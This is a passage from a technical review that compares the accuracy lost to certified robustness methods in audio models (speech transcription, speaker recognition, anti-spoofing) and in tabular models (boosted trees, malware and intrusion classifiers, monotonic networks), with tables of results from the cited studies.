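Olivier and Raj did not compute any certificates, because each one would take thousands of transcriptions. They measured how smoothing affects the word error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. They tested both DeepSpeech2, a recurrent transcription network, and a more accurate transformer.

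ROVER combines transcripts by lining up their words by timing and picking the most common word at each position. If three noisy copies of a recording are transcribed as "burn the lights off", "turn the light off" and "turn a lights off", the result is "turn the lights off", which matches none of the three. With noise of σ = 0.01, DeepSpeech2 had a word error rate of 27% on a single noisy copy. A majority vote over 100 whole transcripts left the rate at 27%, while ROVER lowered it to 20% with 16 transcripts.

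Olivier and Raj also tried to help the system cope with noise by adding a filter that estimates the noise and removes some of it before transcription. For DeepSpeech2 only, they tried further training on noisy recordings. The table shows word error rates on unattacked recordings.

| System | No smoothing | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, one noisy copy | 9.7% | 27% | 63% |
| DeepSpeech2, filter and ROVER | – | 14% | 26% |
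| DeepSpeech2, noise training and ROVER | – | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer, one noisy copy | 5.7% | 12% | 35% |
| Transformer, filter and ROVER | – | 8.1% | 15% |

With noise training, smoothing did not measurably raise the word error rate at σ = 0.01 and raised it by about 2 points at σ = 0.02. With only the filter, smoothing at σ = 0.02 raised it by 16 points for DeepSpeech2 and 9 points for the transformer. Most of the improvement came from the training. At σ = 0.02, training alone lowered DeepSpeech2's word error rate from 63% to 16%, and ROVER lowered it by another 4 points.

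Smoothing appears to reduce accuracy more in a smaller test. On the first 100 recordings, which Olivier and Raj used for their attacks, the word error rate was 8% without smoothing, 11% at σ = 0.01 and 14% at σ = 0.02. The loss of accuracy also depends on the baseline. The smoothed DeepSpeech2 is about as accurate as the original, but replacing the unsmoothed transformer with it would raise the word error rate from 5.7% to 9%.

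The smoothed systems were much harder to attack. Making the undefended DeepSpeech2 produce a sentence of the attacker's choice took noise 27 decibels below the speech. With noise training and smoothing at σ = 0.02, it took noise only 8 decibels below the speech, which is clearly audible. But for ten seconds of speech with an amplitude of 0.05, a 99% pass rate at the same σ would certify only changes at least 53 decibels below the speech. Nobody knows whether a better attack could succeed with noise between 8 and 53 decibels below the speech.

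The proof also applies to the transcript of one noisy copy, but the measured systems combine transcripts of 16 copies. If developers treat the combined transcript as a single random output, a change to the recording shifts all 16 copies. The total shift is √16 = 4 times as large, so the certified radius is a quarter as large for the same pass rate. Combining transcripts may raise the pass rate, but a 99% rate would have to rise to almost exactly 100% to restore the original radius.

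### Removing the noise before classification

Developers who cannot retrain a model depend on removing the noise, and their choice of denoiser affects accuracy. Olivier and Raj found that a neural speech enhancer did worse than their simple filter, probably because its training data contained real-world noise rather than Gaussian noise.

A diffusion model, by contrast, learns to turn Gaussian noise into realistic data step by step, so it is well suited to denoising for smoothing. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) places one in front of an unchanged audio classifier. The method starts the model at the diffusion step whose noise level matches the smoothing noise, and the model removes the noise from there.

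Smoothing with a denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing without one, except at small radii when σ was 0.5. Certified accuracy at small radii is usually close to clean accuracy, so the denoiser may not reduce the accuracy loss at that noise level. The study also found that louder noise lowers accuracy on ordinary recordings even with the denoiser.

### Recognizing speakers

Noise seems to interfere less with identifying a speaker than with recognizing the words. Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021), in *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, smoothed an x-vector network, which condenses a recording of any length into a single vector representing the voice. The network had to identify which of 40 LibriSpeech speakers was talking. The table shows its clean accuracy with and without additional training on Gaussian noise.

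| Layers trained with Gaussian noise | No smoothing | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 87.3% | – |
| Last two | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 97.0% | – |
| All | 99.4% | – | – | 98.0% | 92.5% |

For speech with an amplitude of 0.05, noise of σ = 0.2 is 12 decibels louder than the voice. When all its layers were trained with noise, the network still identified 98% of recordings correctly, 2 points below the original network. Without that training, its accuracy fell by almost 13 points.

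Accuracy probably fell so little partly because the network had already learned from recordings with background noise and echoes, and from more than 6,000 voices, before Joshi and colleagues adapted it to the 40 speakers. Another likely reason is that telling 40 people apart is easy, as the 100% baseline shows. The test has 1,283 recordings, so a loss of 2 points is about 26 errors. Joshi and colleagues consider error rates below 2.3% too small to measure with confidence on this test.

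Each prediction used a single noisy copy of the recording because more copies did not improve accuracy. The results therefore measure how noise affects clean accuracy, but a certificate would need thousands of copies. If 99% of the copies of a recording agreed at σ = 0.2, the certified radius would be 0.47. In a four-second recording, a change of 0.001 to every sample has a magnitude of 0.25, so this certificate would cover it. A change of 0.01 to every sample has a magnitude of 2.5, far outside the radius.

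Attacks nevertheless failed at the larger size. When an attack could change each sample by up to 0.01, the original network's accuracy fell to zero, while the smoothed network was still right for 97.7% of recordings. A network adversarially trained on attacks of up to that size did much worse on both clean and attacked recordings, with accuracies of 75.5% and 39.4%.

The attack results for smoothing may be too optimistic. Joshi and colleagues also combined smoothing with a vocoder, a network that rebuilds the waveform from a compressed description of the speech. This defense reached about 95% to 97% accuracy in the main attack test at per-sample limits of 0.001 and 0.01, but only 70% to 78% when the attack ran for 50 or 100 steps.

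Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) report in *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* that a speaker classifier tolerated much less noise than their classifier for images of road signs, and that its accuracy became very low as noise increased. However, their figures show a similar decline in both experiments. For the speaker experiment, they smoothed a network with three convolutional layers that classified which of 1,172 LibriSpeech speakers was talking, based on features of three-second recordings. The table gives certified accuracy at three noise levels, each double the last.

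| Inputs | σ used | Lowest σ | Middle σ | Highest σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female speakers | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 88.8% | 65.7% | 24.8% |
| Male speakers | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 92.7% | 76.6% | 36.9% |
| Circular road signs | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 77.7% | 56.5% | 31.7% |
| Triangular road signs | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 71.6% | 50.7% | 20.4% |

When the noise level σ quadruples, certified accuracy falls to between 28% and 41% of its starting value in both speaker and road-sign recognition. The decline for speakers happens at noise levels ten times lower, but this alone does not prove that audio is more fragile, because a unit of an audio feature and a unit of pixel brightness are not comparable.

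The contrast with the x-vector network also suggests that the collapse is not typical of speaker recognition. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a smaller network and almost 30 times as many speakers, and they reduced the recordings to 4 kHz, which removes the higher frequencies of the voice. Any of these differences could make the task more sensitive to noise. Their speaker results compare smoothed classifiers only with each other, so they show how accuracy depends on the noise level but not how much accuracy is lost in total by smoothing.

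Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness by predicting the speaker's gender first and then choosing only among speakers of that gender. Certified accuracy changed by between −0.5 and +2.3 points, and the average radius roughly doubled. However, these radii are better treated as estimates than as certificates, because some averages exceed 10σ. Certifying a radius of 10σ would require proof that all but about one in 10²³ noisy copies get the right label, which no feasible number of samples can provide.

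Korzh, Karimov and colleagues later extended smoothing certificates to speaker recognition in a 2025 paper. Park and colleagues cite that paper and Olivier and Raj's transcription study as the only two earlier efforts to certify audio models with smoothing.

### Guarantees against random changes

Some methods verify a finished model without changing its predictions, so its accuracy stays the same. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a network that distinguishes real voices from synthetic ones. Its method, PV-VASM, puts an upper bound on the probability that a random change to a recording, such as a shift in pitch, leads to a wrong label.

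For each recording, PV-VASM draws thousands of altered versions and notes the probability Z that the network gives to the correct class. With two classes, the label is wrong when Z is below one half. For any negative number t, the quantity e^(t(Z − 1/2)) is never negative and is above 1 whenever the label is wrong. Its average is therefore at least as high as the probability of a wrong label:

P(Z < 1/2) ≤ E[e^(t(Z − 1/2))].

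If the network always gives the correct class a probability of 90%, then t = −20 limits the probability of an error to e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. Since the true average is unknown, PV-VASM splits the altered versions into groups and adds a safety margin to the highest group average. It also limits the probability that the resulting bound is too low.

Kushnir and colleagues tested 300 recordings that the network already classified correctly. The table shows the share of these recordings for which PV-VASM could bound the error probability below 1%.

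| Random change | Share of recordings |
|---|---|
| Removing frequencies above 2.5 to 3 kHz | 99.0% |
| Changing the volume by up to 10 dB | 98.7% |
| Removing frequencies below 0.5 to 1 kHz | 87.3% |
| Playing at 0.75 to 1.35 times the speed | 83.0% |
| Shifting the pitch by up to 6 semitones | 61.3% |
| Adding background noise 15 to 30 dB below the speech | 37.3% |
| Adding room echo | 8.7% |

A network can have a low share without being fragile. For background noise, Kushnir and colleagues drew 6,000 versions of each recording instead of 20,000, and for many recordings this was too few to make the bound reliable enough. They acknowledge that it can be hard to tell a loose bound from a real weakness.

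These guarantees cover much larger changes than smoothing certificates do, but they are weaker because an error probability of less than 1% still allows for a few settings that fool the network. An attacker who can choose the setting would look for those. The results describe how the network handles accidental changes and are not comparable with certified accuracy against a worst-case attack.

Kushnir and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on the probability that the network accepts synthetic speech as real. For six speech generators, the bounds ranged from 14% to 52%. After further training on each generator's output, the bounds fell to between 6% and 27%. This training may also change the network's accuracy on other recordings.

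### Verifying recurrent networks

Worst-case proofs are also possible for unmodified speech networks, but so far they cover only tiny changes to the input. In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) verified LSTMs that recognize spoken words. Their method, DeepPrism, includes the feature calculation in the proof, so its guarantee covers changes to the waveform, whereas feature smoothing only guarantees robustness to changes in the features.

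DeepPrism encloses each product in the LSTM's gates between two planes, as POPQORN does for text. It chooses the two planes together so that the space between them has a small volume and surface area, whereas an earlier verifier, Prover, chose them separately. For more precision, DeepPrism can divide the range of the two multiplied inputs into up to 16 rectangles, find planes for each and search for the best combination.

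The table shows the share of recordings that DeepPrism verified on the 35-keyword version of Speech Commands and on a smaller dataset of ten spoken digits. Higher decibel values mean larger changes.

| Size of change | Keywords, one region | Keywords, 16 rectangles | Digits, one region | Digits, 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 14% | 30% | 88% | 91% |
| −85 dB | 8% | 23% | 84% | 89% |
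| −80 dB | 3% | 6% | 72% | 85% |

A change of −80 decibels has one ten-thousandth of the reference amplitude. If the reference is the loudest value a file can store, −90 decibels is about the smallest step in 16-bit audio. Even at −100 decibels, the more precise version verified only 67% of keywords. It also took 11 to 46 times as long as the version with one region.

Fragile predictions, loose bounds or both may explain the low certified shares for keywords. Finer division raised the share at −85 decibels from 8% to 23% without changing the network, so loose bounds are at least part of the reason. Smoothing certified 92% of keywords in the test by Park and colleagues, but that network had only 12 classes and had trained with noise. Those certificates also cover changes limited in total size, while DeepPrism limits the change to each sample.

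### The missing tests of certified training

None of these audio studies reports a model with certified training, so they give no accuracy loss to compare with the loss of up to about 8 points for text classifiers. Lin and colleagues include RNN-Guard, an older method they describe as a certified defense for recurrent networks, but they compare only how many predictions it can verify.

Olivier and Raj explain that this kind of training is hard to adapt to transcription because the bounds depend heavily on the architecture, and recurrent layers and unusual activation functions complicate them. Long inputs add to the difficulty. With the settings that Park and colleagues used, one second of sound becomes about 100 slices of features, and an LSTM's bounds would loosen with each slice it processed. Recognizing short keywords would therefore be the natural place to start. That task also has a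 fixed set of classes, and a normally trained network could provide the baseline that most of the certified audio results lack.

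## How much accuracy does certification cost models of tabular data?

In the main published comparison, certified training lowered the clean accuracy of tree-based models by 0 to 6.5 percentage points on three tabular datasets. These figures probably understate the loss under stronger attacks, because the researchers chose small perturbations for two of the datasets. Trees matter more than neural networks for tabular data. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* that deep networks often match gradient-boosted trees on such data but rarely beat them. Gradient boosting adds up the scores of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it.

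### The exact worst case for stumps

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a final score, called a leaf. A tree that makes only one comparison is a stump. The ensemble below adds the scores of three stumps and predicts the positive class if the total is above zero. Both features lie between 0 and 1.

| Comparison | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|
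| x₁ > 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| x₁ > 0.7 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| x₂ > 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

A row with x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.8 scores 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.2. If an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1, x₁ can fall to 0.35, which lowers the combined score of the first two stumps from 0.7 to −0.1. x₂ stays above 0.5, so its stump still adds 0.5. The lowest possible total is 0.4, so the positive prediction is certified.

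If each feature may change by up to 0.35, x₂ can fall to 0.45, where its stump gives −0.4. The worst total is then −0.5, so there is no certificate. The failure is conclusive here because the row with x₁ = 0.35 and x₂ = 0.45 is a real adversarial example.

The calculation is exact because each stump reads only one feature and the attacker can change each feature independently of the others. The lowest total is therefore the sum of the lowest scores for each feature:

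lowest total = Σₖ min (sum of all stumps that read feature k).

Stumps that use the same feature have to be minimized together in this sum. Suppose the second stump instead gave +0.1 for x₁ above 0.5 and +0.3 otherwise. With changes of up to 0.1, the lowest scores of the first two stumps are −0.2 and +0.1, but the first requires a low x₁ and the second a high one. The lowest score they can reach together is therefore 0.1, rather than the −0.1 obtained by adding their separate minimums.

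In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) used this observation to build a fast verifier. If m stumps read a feature, their combined score takes at most m + 1 different values, so the verifier can check them all. It verified 271,617 rows in 69 milliseconds, while a general-purpose solver took 6.5 minutes.

The shortcut works only if each feature has its own limit. If the limit is on the attacker's total change instead, changing one feature leaves less for the others, so the features can't be treated separately.

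### Larger trees

A tree with several levels compares several features before it reaches a leaf. Finding the exact worst case for an ensemble of such trees is NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore find the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and add up the scores of those leaves. The sum is a lower bound on the ensemble's worst-case score, because one tree's worst leaf may require a low x₁ and another's a high x₁, and no single input can satisfy both.

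The bound becomes nearly exact when the trees are trained with it. On cod-rna, a dataset for detecting RNA that does not code for proteins, the bound certified 52.9% of rows for normally trained trees, while an exact solver certified 58.4%. For trees trained with the bound, the figures were 78.6% and 78.7%.

Certified training chooses each new tree to reduce the bound on the worst-case loss. If a row lies so close to a threshold that the attacker can push it across, the loss is calculated for whichever side is worse. Certified training therefore favors thresholds with few rows nearby, and can reject a more accurate split through a dense group of rows that normal training would choose.

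*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten points. The best ordinary split classifies eight of them correctly, but an attacker can make it wrong on all ten. A split on the other feature gets seven right no matter what the attacker does.

### Results on three tabular datasets

Andriushchenko and Hein tested their method on eleven datasets, eight of which contain images. The table shows the three tabular ones, with the largest permitted change to each feature as a share of that feature's range. Certified accuracy comes from an exact method for every model, including those trained normally or adversarially. The trees have four levels.

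| Dataset and model | Normal, clean | Normal, certified | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, certified | Certified training, clean | Certified training, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (0.3), stumps | 97.1% | 1.5% | 99.3% | 84.7% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Breast cancer (0.3), trees | 99.3% | 19.0% | 100.0% | 73.0% | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Diabetes (0.05), stumps | 75.3% | 45.5% | 72.7% | 66.9% | 72.7% | 68.2% |
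| Diabetes (0.05), trees | 77.3% | 44.8% | 73.4% | 53.2% | 72.7% | 64.3% |
| Cod-rna (0.025), stumps | 95.3% | 57.2% | 77.2% | 73.9% | 88.8% | 77.4% |
| Cod-rna (0.025), trees | 96.6% | 58.4% | 89.1% | 75.2% | 93.1% | 78.7% |

The paper's main results imply that normally trained trees have 62.4% certified accuracy on cod-rna, but its appendix lists 62.4% as their accuracy under attack and 58.4% as the exact result.

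Cod-rna gives the most reliable measurement because it has 271,617 test rows. Certified training lowered clean accuracy there by 3.5 points for trees and 6.5 points for stumps. The error rate doubled for trees, from 3.4% to 6.9%, and more than doubled for stumps. Replacing normal trees with certified stumps would lower accuracy by 7.8 points.

The other two test sets are tiny. The 4.6-point loss for trees on diabetes is a difference of seven patients out of 154. About 65% of the people in that dataset don't have diabetes, so a model that always predicted "no diabetes" would have roughly that certified accuracy against any change to its input, slightly better than the certified trees. The certified stump model for diabetes is a single stump, which compares one measurement with one threshold.

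Certified training gave higher certified accuracy than adversarial training in every row of the table. On cod-rna it also gave higher clean accuracy, by 4 points for trees and almost 12 for stumps. For neural networks, by contrast, adversarial training usually preserves more clean accuracy than certified training. Andriushchenko and Hein attribute the difference to their bound, which is tight and fast to compute.

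Boosting may also be poorly suited to adversarial training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues note that it never revises earlier trees, so adversarial examples found late in training cannot correct those trees. However, certified training does not always give higher clean accuracy than adversarial training. With eight-level trees on cod-rna, adversarial training reached a clean accuracy of 94.4%, one point higher than certified training, though its certified accuracy was almost 10 points lower.

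The losses are small partly because Andriushchenko and Hein permitted smaller changes than earlier work had. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had used 0.2 for both diabetes and cod-rna. Andriushchenko and Hein reduced this to 0.05 and 0.025 respectively so that robust models could still come close to normal accuracy. In their tests of trees with four and eight levels, accuracy on both datasets fell as the change used in training grew. The only gain, a slight one, was on an image task, telling sandals from sneakers.

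### Robust trees without a proof

Chen, Zhang and colleagues train robust trees with a faster approximation. For each possible split, they consider only four cases for the rows that the attacker could push across the threshold: none move, all end up on the left, all end up on the right, or all switch sides. They score the split by the worst of the four. The true worst case may be a different combination, so this training doesn't minimize a proven bound.

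They measured robustness afterwards by searching for the smallest change that flips each correct prediction. The table shows the average size of that change for six tabular datasets. This search is an attack, so the figures are not certificates.

| Dataset | Change used in training | Clean, normal | Clean, robust | Smallest change found, normal | Smallest change found, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
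| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.215 | 0.411 |
| Diabetes | 0.2 | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.060 | 0.139 |
| Cod-rna | 0.2 | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| Covtype | 0.2 | 87.7% | 84.7% | 0.061 | 0.081 |
| HIGGS | 0.05 | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Ijcnn1 | 0.1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.047 | 0.054 |

Accuracy rose slightly on the two small medical datasets and fell by 2 to 8.5 points on the four large ones. The size of the change used in training is a poor guide to how robust the model becomes. On cod-rna, Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained against changes of 0.2, but an attack could fool the resulting model with an average change of only 0.062. An exact solver found even smaller changes, 0.054 for the robust model and 0.034 for the normal one.

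Adding trees recovers some accuracy but can reduce robustness. On covtype, where the task is to predict the type of forest in an area, the robust model's accuracy rose from 77.5% with 20 trees to 89.4% with 200, still 3.6 points below the normal model's 93.0% with the same number. Over the same range, the average change needed to fool the robust model fell from 0.125 to 0.073. On cod-rna, the robust model with 200 trees reached 92.5% accuracy but had lost most of its advantage in robustness, since a change of 0.058 was enough to fool it, compared with 0.052 for the normal model.

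Andriushchenko and Hein retrained these robust trees with their own smaller changes and verified them exactly. On the diabetes dataset, the trees had a clean accuracy of 77.9%, slightly above that of normal trees, but their certified accuracy was 59.7%, 4.6 points below that of certified training. On cod-rna, certified training was about 3 points better in both clean and certified accuracy.

### Exact smoothing of stumps

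Randomized smoothing usually estimates the vote by sampling thousands of noisy copies of the input. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) showed in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* how to calculate a stump ensemble's vote exactly, so the certificate cannot be false and the model never has to abstain.

In the example with three stumps, suppose we add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to both features of the row (0.45, 0.8). x₁ falls to 0.4 or below in 42% of the noisy copies, and x₂ falls to 0.5 or below in 11.5%. The total is negative only when both happen, in about 5% of copies (0.42 × 0.115). The positive class therefore gets about 95% of the vote, and the Gaussian formula gives a certified radius of about 0.42.

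This is more than the distance to the original ensemble's decision boundary, 0.30. The certificate is still correct because smoothing creates a different classifier. For a row with x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, the original ensemble predicts the negative class, while the smoothed one predicts the positive class with 75% of the vote. Such disagreements can lower or raise clean accuracy.

With many features there are too many combinations to list, so Horváth and colleagues add the features one at a time and track only the probability of each possible running total. They round the leaf scores to a grid, typically of 100 values, to keep the number of totals manageable.

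The table shows their results for boosted ensembles on two tabular datasets. Here the limit applies to the combined change in all features, measured as either the sum of the individual changes or the Euclidean length.

| Dataset | Limit on the change | Clean, normal | Clean, smoothed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Sum of 1.0 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 83.9% |
| Breast cancer | Length of 0.7 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 82.5% |
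| Diabetes | Sum of 0.05 | 74.7% | 77.9% | 72.1% |
| Diabetes | Length of 0.05 | 74.7% | 79.9% | 71.4% |

Clean accuracy rose in all four tests, by up to 5.2 points. Training with noise may reduce overfitting on such small datasets, but the gain also depends on the baseline. Andriushchenko and Hein's normal trees reached 77.3% on diabetes, and using them as the baseline would halve the largest gain.

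On the diabetes dataset, these certificates cover less than they seem to. They limit the Euclidean length of the change to 0.05, so an attacker can move one feature by 0.05 or all eight by about 0.018 each, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein let all eight move by 0.05 at once.

Horváth and colleagues also certified models against changes to categorical features, such as a person's occupation. For each of these features, they calculate how far the score could fall if the attacker picked the worst category. If the attacker may change two features, they subtract the two largest falls from the score. They tested this on a credit dataset and on Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person has a high income. The table shows certified accuracy averaged over the two classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

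| Categories changed | Adult, numbers fixed | Adult, numbers changed by up to 0.5 | Credit, numbers fixed | Credit, numbers changed by up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 74.1% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 52.7% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 13.6% | 7.8% |

On the credit data, certified accuracy against a change to one categorical feature is almost as low as the accuracy of always giving the same answer. Leaving out the categorical features would avoid this weakness but reduce clean accuracy from 74.1% to 56.1%.

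### Very small changes on six datasets

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight ways to train trees on six datasets. For each dataset, they searched for the size of change that would flip about 10% of the correct predictions of an ordinary random forest, which combines the votes of many separately trained trees, and used that size as the permitted change.

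The table compares an ordinary forest with two robust methods. Groot is a forest that chooses each split by its worst-case result, and Robust Boost is Andriushchenko and Hein's method. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then accuracy against every permitted change as computed by an exact solver.

| Dataset | Permitted change | Ordinary forest | Groot | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
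| Wine | 0.05 | 97%, 86% | 97%, 86% | 94%, 83% |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92%, 83% | 94%, 92% | 92%, 90% |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73%, 70% | 70%, 69% | 73%, 72% |
| Adult | 0.0033 | 85%, 84% | 85%, 84% | 85%, 85% |
| Malware prediction | 0.007 | 58%, 41% | 59%, 58% | 60%, 60% |
| Card fraud | 0.00015 | 77%, 10% | 77%, 76% | 78%, 78% |

The robust models range from 3 points less accurate than the ordinary forest to 2 points more accurate. On the wine data, a single test row accounts for 3 points. Gerlach and colleagues tuned every model, including the ordinary forest, for both clean accuracy and robustness. A forest tuned only for accuracy might have been a more accurate baseline.

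Models can sometimes gain a lot of robustness without losing accuracy, as they did on the fraud data. The ordinary forest's accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, a much larger drop than the perturbation size was meant to cause, while both robust methods lost at most one point. The ordinary forest must have placed thresholds extremely close to most of the rows.

On Adult, by contrast, the certificate covers almost nothing. Ages in that dataset run from 17 to 90, so one year is about 0.014 of the range, four times the permitted change. Because ages are recorded in whole years, the permitted change is too small to alter them. Unsurprisingly, even the ordinary forest lost only one point.

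Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted models looked robust because they mostly predicted the larger class. In the German credit data, 70% of applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would be 70% accurate, and none of the models in that row does much better.

Robust models also take longer to train. On the fraud data, Robust Boost took 47 minutes, Groot 2.5 seconds and the ordinary forest a third of a second.

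### Networks for malware and network traffic

Certified neural networks for tabular data are used mainly in security, because attackers have a clear reason to disguise their inputs. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognize malicious PDF files. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, metadata and scripts. Each input feature is 1 if the file contains a particular path through this tree and 0 if it doesn't.

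The attacker may insert or delete whole branches of the tree. Adding to the "pages" branch can switch at most 1,195 features from 0 to 1, so the permitted files all lie in a box where these features range from 0 to 1 and the rest stay fixed. The box contains 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations of 0s and 1s. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained the network with symbolic intervals, a method related to interval bound propagation that gives tighter bounds.

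The certified network had a clean accuracy of 99.74%. It provably recognized 92.27% of malicious test files, averaged over three kinds of attack. Hidost, an uncertified classifier that uses the same type of features, reached about 99.8% in an earlier study, so certification seems to have lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, though the two classifiers used different data.

The certified network does worse on false alarms, flagging 0.56% of harmless files, compared with less than 0.06% for Hidost. A mail service that scans a million harmless PDFs would block 5,600 of them instead of fewer than 600. But adversarial training has done far worse in this field. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that it raised the false alarm rate to as much as 85% for one PDF classifier and to 67% for an Android malware classifier.

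In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) applied smoothing to two 8-billion-parameter language models that classify network connections from a text version of each table row. Li added noise only to the 14 to 27 features that an attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes, and not to those that depend on the other computer's replies.

Without training on noisy rows, certified accuracy was 14% to 33% in three of four tests and 57% in the fourth. With that training it was 68% to 100%, so smoothing reduced clean accuracy by at most 32 points, and in the best case not at all. On a third dataset, certified accuracy was at most 24% with the usual training, but rose to 69% and 76% when Li used more noisy copies.

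On one dataset, adding noise only to the features the attacker controls raised certified accuracy by 4 to 19 points over a model trained and smoothed with noise on every feature. However, adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen features did about as well, so the benefit seems to come from disturbing fewer features, whichever they are. The choice of features still matters for the guarantee, because a certificate over random features would not cover the changes the attacker can make.

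### Networks with monotonic features

Some guarantees for tabular models concern the direction of a change and not its size. For example, a lender may want proof that a model is monotonic in income, meaning that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. Monotonicity can also protect a malware detector. If the detector's score can only rise with the number of suspicious objects in a file, an attacker cannot make the file look harmless by adding any number of them.

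One way to get this guarantee is to limit how steeply a network's output can fall. Suppose the score g(x) never falls by more than λ for each unit of increase in any feature. Adding λ times each monotonic feature cancels the steepest possible fall, so

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the monotonic features)

can never decrease when one of those features increases. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) uses Lipschitz-constrained networks of this kind and reports results as good as or better than earlier monotonic methods on data about criminal reoffending, loan defaults, heart disease and blog posts.

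*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) reports that its networks are more accurate than a monotonic version of XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) extends the comparison to newer methods. All the models in these comparisons guarantee monotonicity, so the results don't measure how much accuracy a model loses by guaranteeing it.

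Requiring monotonicity may reduce accuracy only slightly, because the constraint usually applies to few features and often agrees with the data. Only 5 of the 28 features in the loan dataset are monotonic, and 8 of the 280 in the blog dataset. If higher income goes with fewer defaults, a model loses little by being unable to learn the opposite. But monotonicity doesn't provide a certified radius, so a monotonic model may still change its decision when income falls by one dollar.

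### What counts as a realistic change to a row?

Most certificates for trees cover a box in which every feature can change by up to the same share of its range. This makes the proof easier but often doesn't match how a table row can change in practice.

Scaling is the first difficulty. Suppose a bank's customers earn between $0 and $10 million a year. If the bank scales income to between 0 and 1, a change of 0.05 equals $500,000, enough to make almost any customer rich. If it removed everyone who earns more than $200,000 before scaling, the same change would equal $10,000. The certificate and the accuracy lost to it can therefore depend on a few extreme rows that have nothing to do with the attacker.

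Categories have no natural distance between them. Gerlach and colleagues numbered them, which arbitrarily places some close together and others far apart. Li did the same for the type of network service. With 66 services, a change of about 0.015 switches to the next service on the list, while switching from the first to the last takes a change of 1. Horváth and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how many categories change.

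Yes-or-no features cause a similar problem. Li's certificates for intrusion detection have typical radii of 0.45 to 0.96. Flipping a flag in a packet header from 0 to 1 is a change of 1, so a certificate with a radius below 1 doesn't cover it, though a real attacker can do it easily. Li nevertheless argues that the certificates are conservative for flags, because the attacker's budget is too small to flip one.

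Features that count something can make the box too large to be useful. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain that they could not use the features of PDFrate, another malware classifier, because these include the number of pages. An attacker can insert as many harmless pages as they like, so the count has no realistic upper limit. A feature that records only whether a type of object is present can only be 0 or 1.

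Borrowers can change some columns, such as the requested loan amount, but not others, such as past defaults. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) limits attacks to columns that can change. Under two standard attacks, a logistic regression model's ability to rank defaulters above other borrowers fell from 0.904 to 0.862, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This moderate drop suggests that a certificate over every column may sacrifice accuracy to defend against impossible attacks. A fairness proof, however, has to vary columns that an applicant can't change, such as sex or ethnicity, to show that they don't affect the decision.

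Columns also depend on each other. A loan's monthly payment follows from its amount, interest rate and duration, and an average packet size has to lie between the smallest and the largest. The credit dataset used by Djilani and colleagues has 28 features and 9 such rules, and their hospital dataset has 186 features and 31 rules. A box can include rows that break these rules. A certificate over the box is still valid for the realistic rows inside it, but protecting rows that can't exist may reduce the model's accuracy.

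Researchers who study attacks already take such rules into account. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, for example, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used an attack that produces only valid rows from data on incomes, phishing websites and bank marketing. The certificates described above mostly don't use such rules. The clearest exception is the work on PDF malware by Chen, Wang and colleagues, who started from what an attacker can do to a file and then worked out which features would change.

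### Tabular foundation models

Newer models such as TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers pretrained on many artificial tables. They take labeled rows and a new row as input and make a prediction for the new row without further training. No robustness certificate appears to have been published for these models, so how much certification would reduce their accuracy is unknown.

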